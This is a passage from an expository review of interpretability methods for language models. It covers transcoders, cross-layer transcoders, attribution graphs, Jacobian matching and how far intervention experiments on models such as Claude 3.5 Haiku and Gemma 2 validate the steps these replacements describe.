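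Neither graph score would reveal the problem. A graph with perfect transcoders would have no error nodes, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1, but it still would not explain why Haiku chose B. A high score therefore means the features account for most of the computation *given the attention patterns*. In their study of memory, Mao and colleagues are careful to limit their reports of no detectable signal for an operation to the MLP pathway they traced. The operation could still have a mechanism that works by changing attention.

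The graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and other features suppress them when a question is about a famous person. To explain why Haiku answers, a researcher needs to know why the declining features are off. Ameisen and colleagues worked around the omission by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active for one of the names. This works when the researcher already suspects which contrast matters. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and they have no general way to find the ones whose inactivity affected the output.

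## Can a replacement give the right outputs by the wrong steps?

An attribution graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong computation, because zero reconstruction error on the training data means only that the replacement agrees with the original on that data. Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of a number, and every training input is positive. A transcoder that copies its input would have no error on these inputs, but given −2 it would output −2 instead of the MLP's 2.

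Ameisen and colleagues hope to limit this problem by training on a broad range of text and by making their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) match the MLP output at every layer. Broader data would help in the example, because it would include negative numbers. But a replacement could give the right output for every possible input and still take different steps from the original network. Nobody knows all the steps of a large language model, so researchers have looked for this problem in small networks that they understand completely.

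### A feature for a single data point

Olah used a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It needs two ReLUs per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the left-hand ReLU gives 0 and the right-hand one gives 0.4. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same pairs of ReLUs, so by default it gets the steps right.

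Olah then made one input appear again and again, in about 5% of the data. This input, $p$, has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for it, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(w\,(p \cdot x) - b\big)$$

to the output. With $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the input $p$ gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes exactly the right answer, $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$. Very few other inputs activate it, because their first three numbers would have to add up to more than 2.

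The original network has no such feature and handles $p$ as three separate numbers. Real networks memorise some of their training text, and a transcoder ought to have features for whatever they memorise, but in this example only the transcoder has memorised anything.

The sparsity penalty explains why. If the transcoder handles $p$ in the same way as the original, three features have to be active, but the special feature can do the job alone. If each active feature costs $\lambda$ and $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the average saving is

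$$r\,(3\lambda - \lambda) = 2r\lambda$$

This depends on the product of the repetition and the penalty, and Olah found that the same product controls whether these features form.

To get this saving, the ordinary features must stay off when the input is $p$, which makes them slightly wrong on other inputs. Suppose the feature for the first number changes from $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ to $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$. On $p$ this gives $\text{ReLU}(-0.2)$, which is 0. But if $x_2$ is −0.5 and every other number is 0, the feature activates at 0.3 when it should be off. Olah saw a distortion like this, where the features for the first three positions had rotated so that $p$ no longer activated them. If $p$ is common enough, the saving on $p$ outweighs the extra error on other inputs.

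### Jacobian matching

The transcoder's output for $p$ is correct, so reconstruction error on $p$ can't reveal the problem. A small change to the input can. If the second number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network's second output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same. The special feature depends on the sum of the three numbers, so it raises all three outputs by 0.1. For the first three positions, the Jacobians at $p$ are

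$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is an output and each column an input.

Olah proposed adding the squared difference between these tables to the transcoder's training loss, a method called Jacobian matching. In this example the difference is 6, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive, but there is a shortcut. For a random direction $v$, the quantity

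$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

compares how the two layers respond to a small change in that direction. Averaged over random directions, it is proportional to the full squared difference, and it takes little computation.

There is good reason to expect Jacobian matching to work for a single layer of ReLUs. The layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term is the product of that neuron's input and output weights. The Jacobian therefore reflects which neurons are active and what each one does, but not irrelevant details such as their order. In the toy network, Jacobian matching removed the feature for $p$, although the features for the first three positions remained slightly rotated.

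One limit Olah describes is that a transcoder can avoid a penalty on the sum of activations by learning features with very large weights and very negative offsets. For example, a feature with a weight of 100 and an activation of 0.001 has a large effect on the Jacobian but adds almost nothing to the penalty. The tanh penalty makes this harder because it is closer to a count of active features.

Superposition causes a different difficulty. If the original network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, a small change to the input will slightly change how the network represents those things. Olah regards these side effects as an artefact that the transcoder shouldn't copy, so a perfect match would be the wrong goal. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

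Sparsity also limits the match. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of 0.3 for a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B. That transcoder has about 47 active features per token, so its output can respond to changes in at most about 47 independent directions of the 2,560-dimensional residual stream. If the MLP responded equally strongly to all 2,560, even the best possible transcoder with 47 active features would score only $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or about 0.14. Real MLPs respond more to some directions than others, which raises the maximum possible score, but probably no dictionary this sparse could score near 1.

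The limit on rank doesn't explain everything. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders of different sizes in the 18-layer research model and found that Jacobian similarity appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew, although reconstruction error usually falls with size.

### A language model with known neurons

Olah's network is tiny, and its repeated data point is artificial. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) came closer to a real language model by training a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active contribute on any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. This is the kind of structure that a transcoder is supposed to find.

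Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features, 8 of them active at a time, on the middle layer, so an exact copy was possible. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01. They then matched each neuron's output vector to the closest output vector in the transcoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder had recovered much of the structure, but it reached an error of 1% without recovering the same parts.

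This average counts every neuron equally, while reconstruction error gives most weight to the neurons that contribute most to the output. The transcoder might have matched the frequently active neurons almost perfectly and missed many that rarely activate. It would then be incomplete, which is less worrying than if it used a different mechanism.

In the same experiment, the transcoder's features were closer to the network's true features than those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), even though a transcoder is used to make a stronger claim about the network. An SAE trained on the MLP's output had an error of 0.038, and its decoder vectors matched the neurons' output vectors with an average similarity of only 0.465. The SAE's higher error is surprising, because rebuilding a vector from itself should be easier than predicting it. The transcoder still did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed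 the number of active features or the type of sparsity. Training a dictionary to predict outputs from inputs seems to rule out some wrong dictionaries that reconstruction alone allows.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A CLT can go wrong in a way that a transcoder for one layer can't, because its features write to later layers as well as their own. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and it computes

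$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network's first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines the results:

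$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Take the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, for which both XORs are true:

| Neuron | Input to the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $f$ | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| $g$ | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| $h$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $i$ | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

If $d$ changes to −1, then $c$ and $d$ are equal, $h$ falls to 0, and so does $i$. The second layer can't produce the right answer without the results of the first.

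Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all at the first layer. Four of these each fired on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four fired when one of the XORs was false.

A simplified version of one such feature is

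$$F = \text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

On the input in the table, the four terms add up to 4 and $F$ is 1. Changing any one input lowers the total to 2 and makes $F$ 0. Whenever $F$ is active, it can write the correct values of $e$ and $h$ into the first layer's output and the correct value of $i$ into the second layer's. Four such features, one for each true case, give the right $i$ on all 16 inputs.

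The resulting graph would have arrows from the inputs to $i$, with nothing passing through $e$ or $h$. If a researcher tests this by setting $e$ to 0 after the first layer, $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 - 1) = 0$ in the original network but stays at 1 in the replacement, because $F$ has already supplied that value.

Lange and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on this network. These had perfect reconstruction too, but the second one took its input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original neuron does. It could also have used $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, because their values are still in the residual stream at that point. Since reconstruction was perfect in both cases, reconstruction error could not have been used to identify the right dictionary.

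### Why extra decoders cost so little

The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, so writing to four layers instead of one only doubles the length.

The tanh reduces the penalty further. With an activation of 1 and both constants in the penalty set to 1, the penalty is $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96, for a feature that writes to four layers, and $4\tanh(1)$, or 3.05, for four separate features that write to one layer each. A CLT that uses TopK instead of a penalty limits only the number of active features, so extra decoders don't count toward the limit.

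In the Boolean network, the CLT needs some active features at the first layer anyway, to reproduce $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Having those features write $i$ as well adds little to the training loss. Activating a feature at the second layer would add much more and wouldn't lower the reconstruction error, which is already zero. The same incentive produced the feature for $p$ in Olah's network, but here it can lead the CLT to skip a whole layer.

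The incentive has limits, because a lookup table can become very large. Each XOR is true in two ways, so a network that combined ten XORs instead of two would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, true cases, and the shortcut would need a feature for each. The faithful solution would need only 20 features for the first layer and one for the second. The penalty counts only active features, so it wouldn't discourage the larger table, but the dictionary might not have enough features for it. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for much of what a real language model does.

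### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs skip steps in real language models, they should rely disproportionately on their early features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, both with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's L0 (the average number of active features) was often more than three times as high at the first layer as at later layers. The PLTs were also trained jointly, but their L0 was similar across layers, so the CLT's high first-layer L0 probably doesn't come from the activations themselves.

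They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised texts, handwritten prompts and sentences from the web. With PLTs, every layer contributed a similar amount to the predicted token, whereas with a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features at the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but neither distinguishes a skipped step from a merged repetition. A CLT is designed to merge repetitions, and doing so would raise L0 at the start of the network and shift attribution there, just as skipping steps would. The CLT and PLTs in the Gemma comparison also came from different developers, so training differences may explain some of the contrast.

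Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph for this prediction contains one group of features that promote forms of the word "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs and is active on lists of them. Lange and colleagues concluded from this graph that the network uses its general knowledge of grammar, with a small memorised correction. The prediction looks like pure memorisation in the CLT graph, because the "sell" features there draw mainly on features at the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or fire almost everywhere.

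The CLT had no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs, though Lange and colleagues have some evidence that these features matter in the original network. The features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations modestly against these features, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on an invented licence that Gemma could not have memorised. The grammar features therefore aren't specific to the memorised text, and merging them into a feature for the MIT licence would be misleading.

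This still doesn't settle which graph is right about the MIT licence itself. Pushing activations along a direction shows that the network can respond to it, but the network might normally produce "sell" in another way. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing Gemma's true steps they have only indirect evidence. The CLT could be correctly showing a memorised lookup while the PLTs show intermediate steps that the network doesn't take. They also can't explain why CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest for a dictionary that favours lookup tables.

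Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured how much of its squared decoder length goes to later layers rather than its own. Features that wrote more to later layers tended to look less like any neuron in the original network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But the same pattern could appear even if the connections did follow it, since a feature that several layers compute together wouldn't closely resemble a neuron in any one of them.

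Crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary, give some reason to doubt the innocent explanation. They learn one set of features for several layers at once, and their decoder weights are typically spread evenly across those layers. Yet *fmxcoders* reports that, on average, only one or two layers drive each feature's activation. Crosscoders read and predict different things from CLTs, but the result shows that a feature's decoder can span many layers even when the feature doesn't.

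### When is a shorter path a fair summary?

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of skipped steps in their own work. They gave their research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The PLT graph contained a seven-link path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced all of these features with features at the first layer.

If each layer only strengthens the same signal, showing one Copenhagen feature instead of seven is a reasonable summary that loses little. It also makes the graph more robust, because a single missing feature is enough to stop a researcher from tracing the path back to the prompt. If a PLT dictionary has a 90% chance of containing the right feature at each of seven steps, the whole chain will be intact only 48% of the time.

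Besides repetition, the PLT graph showed some Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way too, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. They are right to make this conditional, because the evidence for the reinforcement comes from the PLT, which is also a replacement model.

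Lange and colleagues suggest treating layers that add to the same direction as one large layer, which a single feature can fairly represent. If a later layer instead uses what an earlier layer wrote to produce something in a different direction, there are two steps. By this standard, the seven Copenhagen features could be one step, but a chain that goes from Copenhagen to Denmark and back should not be. If the network does follow that chain, suppressing Denmark halfway through should weaken the later Copenhagen signal, and a reader of the CLT graph would have no reason to expect that.

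Transcoders often represent addition with features such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5". A hundred features like this would cover every pair of final digits. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call this description accurate in a sense but think it misses important structure. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically, so that a few simple transformations can add any pair. If so, these features would give the right sums by steps the transformer doesn't use, even though each feature is easy to verify.

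Olah would distinguish an explanation that is untrue to the mechanism from one that is true but needlessly complicated. A hundred lookup features could be a complicated description of a simple rule, which mostly makes the explanation harder to read. The description becomes false once someone concludes from it that the network stores a hundred separate facts.

### How far can the steps diverge?

Olah's main reason for optimism is that a transcoder has to match the network after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every operation would probably be the same program. A transcoder can diverge for only one nonlinear step before its output must match the network's again, which is a much tighter constraint than matching only the final prediction.

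The argument works better for PLTs than for CLTs. In the Boolean network, the CLT matched the output of both layers exactly, but it computed the second output from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's results. A sorting program that did the same would compute every intermediate arrangement directly from the starting list. Its memory would match at every step, although no step depended on the one before. Training a CLT to match each layer teaches it to produce the right intermediate results but doesn't require it to use them in later steps.

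Even a PLT can compute the right outputs by wrong steps, though the constraint limits how wrong they can be. The feature for $p$ appeared in a single-layer network, and small differences at each layer could add up to a large one over the whole network. The perturbation tests on real models address how much they add up in practice.

### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

Some researchers would object that wrong steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. A shallow description that always gives the right answer may be more useful than a faithful one that is hard to follow. On this view, the Boolean CLT isn't a convincing example of failure, since it gives the right output for all 16 inputs the network was built for.

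This shortcut gives wrong outputs on some other inputs, though. When $a = 2$ and $b = c = d = -1$, $e$ is 2 in the original network, the other three neurons in the first layer are 0, and $i$ is $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1)$, or 1. A CLT made up of $F$ and its three counterparts gives 0. The shortcut would therefore fail the objectors' test, even though nothing in the training data could have shown the error.

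Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should keep working on new data, but thinks faithfulness requires more than that. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of one would be wrong about the other. Lange considers perfect reconstruction irrelevant because the purpose of a CLT is to help researchers learn how the original network solved the task.

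The difference between the two multipliers matters when people use an explanation to decide what to change inside a network, not just to predict its outputs. Calculating 12 × 3 by repeated addition produces a running total of 24 (12 + 12), while the school method multiplies the 2 and the 1 by 3 separately. Someone who wanted to interrupt the calculation halfway would need to know which of these numbers to look for, and they couldn't find out by testing the network on more multiplication problems.

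## What do interventions on the original network establish?

To find out which steps a network takes, researchers can change an activation inside it and check whether the effects match what the replacement model predicts. Anthropic's experiments on the Dallas prompt are the best-known example.

### From Austin to Sacramento

The attribution graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained many features with related meanings. Lindsey and colleagues sorted them by hand into groups called supernodes, with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say" features promote a particular kind of output. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before running any experiments,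 so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activations. If the graph is right, inhibiting the Dallas features should weaken the Texas and "say Austin" features but not the "say a capital" features, and this is what happened. Haiku answered with other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku continue the sentence with something other than a capital.

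For a more specific test, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with California features in place of the Texas ones. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the second graph, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also changed the answer, although they had to inject features more strongly when the new place was not a US state. They suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism that handles this prompt.

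These results apply to one prompt. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an "execution trace", which can show how a network found the capital of the state containing Dallas but not how it stores facts about capitals in general.

### How to change a feature that writes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to several layers, so researchers can't change its whole effect in one place. They could add the feature's contribution at each layer as the network runs, but this might count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and in the original network the unit at layer 2 causes the unit at layer 3. If researchers add 1 unit at layer 2, layer 3 adds its own unit in response. If they also add 1 unit at layer 3, the total there is 2 units instead of 1.

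Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance how the changed feature would alter each MLP output in that range, and hold the outputs at those values. After the last layer in the range, called the intervention layer, the original network's MLPs run normally. Attention patterns stay as they were on the unchanged prompt.

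Lindsey and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the chosen range of layers after each change. A change at layer 1 can activate new features at layer 2, which can affect layer 3. This includes more of the changed feature's effects, but the replacement model computes the effects inside the range, and errors build up as the method repeatedly turns activations into features and back. Constrained patching gives a cleaner test of a particular path, so they used it for the Haiku experiments.

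### Which results were guaranteed?

Constrained patching guarantees some of the results that seem to confirm a graph. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates feature B by contributing 0.8 to its input. If a researcher reverses the sign of A's activation, the contribution becomes −0.8 and B's input falls by 1.6.

If B takes its input from the residual stream at the intervention layer, this fall in B's activation is certain. Constrained patching holds fixed everything else that could affect B, and researchers calculate B's activation with the CLT's own encoder. The experiment therefore only repeats the multiplication that produced the arrow from A to B. It would give the same result even if the original network did not use B.

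The effects on C and the token do test the graph. If C comes after the intervention layer, the original network's MLPs have to turn the change in the residual stream into a change in C. If the MLPs don't do what the graph attributes to B, C may stay active. Ameisen and colleagues say that the effect on B comes "for free" and that they care about what happens after it.

Some of the fall in the Texas features may therefore have been guaranteed, depending on the layers involved. But Haiku could have kept answering "Austin", or produced something unrelated to capitals, so the change in its answer was not guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important evidence, partly because an output is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the CLT's encoder.

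The injected California features might produce "Sacramento" directly, without a later step that looks up a capital, but the experiment on the "say a capital" features counts against this. In that experiment, the Texas features were still available but Haiku stopped naming a capital, so representing the state doesn't seem to be enough to produce the answer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that this kind of test is partly independent of the replacement model, because the result comes from Haiku itself. If the replacement model misrepresented Haiku, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. But they note that the features being changed still belong to the transcoder. Strictly, the experiment shows that Haiku responds as predicted to changes in certain directions that come from the transcoder and that people labelled "Texas"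 and "California".

An arithmetic experiment shows how easy it is to read too much into one successful prediction. Haiku correctly answers 95 to "36+59". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, which fits the broader claim that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, but together they don't support the more detailed explanation that the remaining digit replaces the suppressed one.

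### Testing whole graphs

In a case study, researchers test a few paths they have chosen. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three systematic tests of how well graphs predict the effects of interventions more generally.

They first tested effects on the output by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after. A feature's influence score, which counts all of its paths to the output, predicted this effect better than its direct arrow to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning a graph.

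They then tested the effects of features on each other, again on 20 prompts. They removed each feature with constrained patching over three layers, starting at the layer it reads from, and recorded how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the measured effect. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, while 0.72 means that the graph's ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the measured ranking.

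This is good evidence that graphs contain information about the original network, but the test is lenient. It does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones, so a prediction can count as a success even if the graph shows one feature activating another that it actually suppresses. Some of the later features must also read within the three patched layers, where the method guarantees the direct effects. Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on an unmodified image generator, removing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on others. They describe their per-layer transcoders as comparable in accuracy to the CLT, though the two tests were not identical.

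The strictest test, run on the 18-layer research model rather than Haiku, compared the local replacement model with the original network. The local model has the recorded errors added back, so the two start with identical activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both at one token and compared how the activations shifted at each later layer. They tried changing a feature, pushing the activations in the direction a feature's encoder responds to, and pushing them in a random direction. They consider changing a feature the most natural of the three.

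One layer after the intervention, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two shifts each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

So at this point, the local model gets the size of the effect roughly right, but its direction is off by about 37 degrees.

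The disagreement grew over later layers, as the direction got gradually worse and the size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is that the local model keeps the recorded divisors when it rescales the residual stream. In the original network, a change that makes the stream larger also makes the divisor larger, which limits how far the change can grow.

Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and worse at predicting the size of those effects, even though they had lower reconstruction errors. Per-layer transcoders were about as good as CLTs at predicting the direction. Their squared errors were lower one layer after the intervention, but then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders.

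The growth of these errors matters for claims about multi-step reasoning, since a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin crosses many layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". The successful case studies are consistent with this, because predicting that Haiku will name a different capital is much easier than predicting every activation that leads to that answer.

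### Strong pushes, large groups and the best layer

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the network's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore set features to negative multiples of their original activations, and when they inject a new feature, they often make it much more active than normal. They call their choice of strength "somewhat ad hoc". In one experiment, the 18-layer model completed an invented organisation's acronym with "DAG". Setting the feature that promotes an A in the second position to −1 times its original activation had little effect, but setting it to −5 times had a visible effect.

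The researchers suspect that they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose the Texas features carry 60% of the network's information about Texas, and the error nodes carry the other 40%. Setting the features to zero would leave that 40% in place. Setting them to a moderate negative value, −2/3 of their original activations, would cancel it.

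A value of −5 would bring the total to −260% of the original signal, which goes beyond removing Texas. CLT features can't have negative activations on real text, so the network may be in a state that no prompt would produce. The experiment then shows how the network responds to that push, which may differ from how it normally behaves.

Ameisen and colleagues also usually change several features at once. If suppressing a group of six features changes the answer, one of them might cause the whole effect, or some might have nothing to do with the group's label. The graph contains a separate prediction for every feature, and these experiments don't test most of them.

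Researchers typically try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature can affect the answer, but it makes the agreement between the graph and the original network look better than it would at a layer chosen in advance. It also doesn't test whether the graph has the right layers.

Holding attention fixed leaves out part of the original network's response, because changing "Dallas" could alter where later tokens attend. The published experiments also use a favourable selection of prompts, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and their case studies are successes.

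### Can a direction control the answer if the network doesn't use it?

A more general objection applies even to a successful intervention. Changing activations along some direction might produce the expected answer although the network itself never uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. Here is a version with numbers. For an input $x$, the network computes

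$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The neuron $h_1$ changes with the input but isn't connected to the output, while $h_2$ is connected but always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and copies in part of its activation from $x = 3$. The full difference between the activations is $(2, 0, 2)$. If the researcher copies only the part along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, the change is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the new activation is $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, which is the answer for $x = 3$. The intervention produces this output without changing $h_3$, because the difference in $h_1$ leads to a change along $(1, 1, 0)$, which also raises $h_2$ from 0 to 1.

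A researcher can detect this by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, here $h_1$, and repeating the copying. Copying along $h_2$ alone does nothing, since $h_2$ is 0 for both inputs. If the effect had survived, that would have been evidence that the direction was genuine.

An intervention can also activate a normally inactive part of the network by putting the network in an unusual state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate only the first or second unit. When a researcher takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between the classes, the units become 0, 0 and 0.5. The network now chooses class A, but only because of the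 third unit, which is inactive on every natural input.

Grant and colleagues found that several common kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural range in real networks. They mention Anthropic's experiments, some of which multiplied feature values by as much as 15. They stress that an unnatural activation can be harmless, for example if it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers. How much an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control the output, for instance, may not care which pathway produces it.

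### Do real interventions find such pathways?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions work through dormant pathways in language models by adding such pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying activations along it from one prompt to another produces the desired answer.

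On a task of choosing "he" or "she", most kinds of planted pathway were responsible for 81–100% of the successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the pathway. Directions that Liu and Chen had trained before planting any pathways could also activate the pathways when applied at up to four times the normal strength. In the two Pythia models, activating the pathways accounted for 39–63% of those directions' successes on the pronoun task.

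The objection is weaker for transcoder features, because Anthropic trained its CLT to predict Haiku's MLP outputs, not to change Haiku's answers. Researchers bring back a little of the problem when they choose the intervention strength and layer that have the most effect, but this is a much smaller search than training a new direction.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a larger change in the output is not, by itself, better evidence that researchers have found what the network uses. The paper compares the effect of each trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. On a benchmark called CausalGym, the trained direction typically scored two to three times as high as the whole activation. This is possible because parts of an activation can have opposing effects. If one part changes the output by +3 and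 the rest by −2, the whole changes it by only +1. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match a natural effect instead of to maximize the effect.

Some evidence from models with nothing planted in them is also reassuring. Liu and Chen tested whether successful interventions depended on neurons being outside their normal range. For standard methods, at most 0.8% did, even though some interventions were up to five times as large as the average natural difference. But when they barred the search from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on neurons outside that range.

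Their check can miss a lot, though. It caught 80–94% of the successes that came through planted pathways with unusual neuron activations, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. They also didn't test CLT features or 15-fold pushes. The results make it less likely that ordinary interventions routinely work by accident, but they don't rule this out for the strongest experiments on Haiku.

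Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that successful steering can be very different from a natural change. They studied function vectors, which researchers make by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over examples of a task. Adding one to a prompt with scrambled examples can make the model do the task anyway. As a reference, Shih and colleagues copied the final token's activations from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and all later ones. The table gives the other effects as a percentage of that one:

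| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Add the vector at natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Add the vector at full size | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Add four other directions at full size | 17.5 to 66.5 | −31.6 to 8.5 |

At full size, the vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, several other directions of the same size worked at least as well, so the vector's success is weak evidence that its particular direction matters. In Llama, only the right vector worked, which is better evidence, but that vector still didn't reproduce a natural activation.

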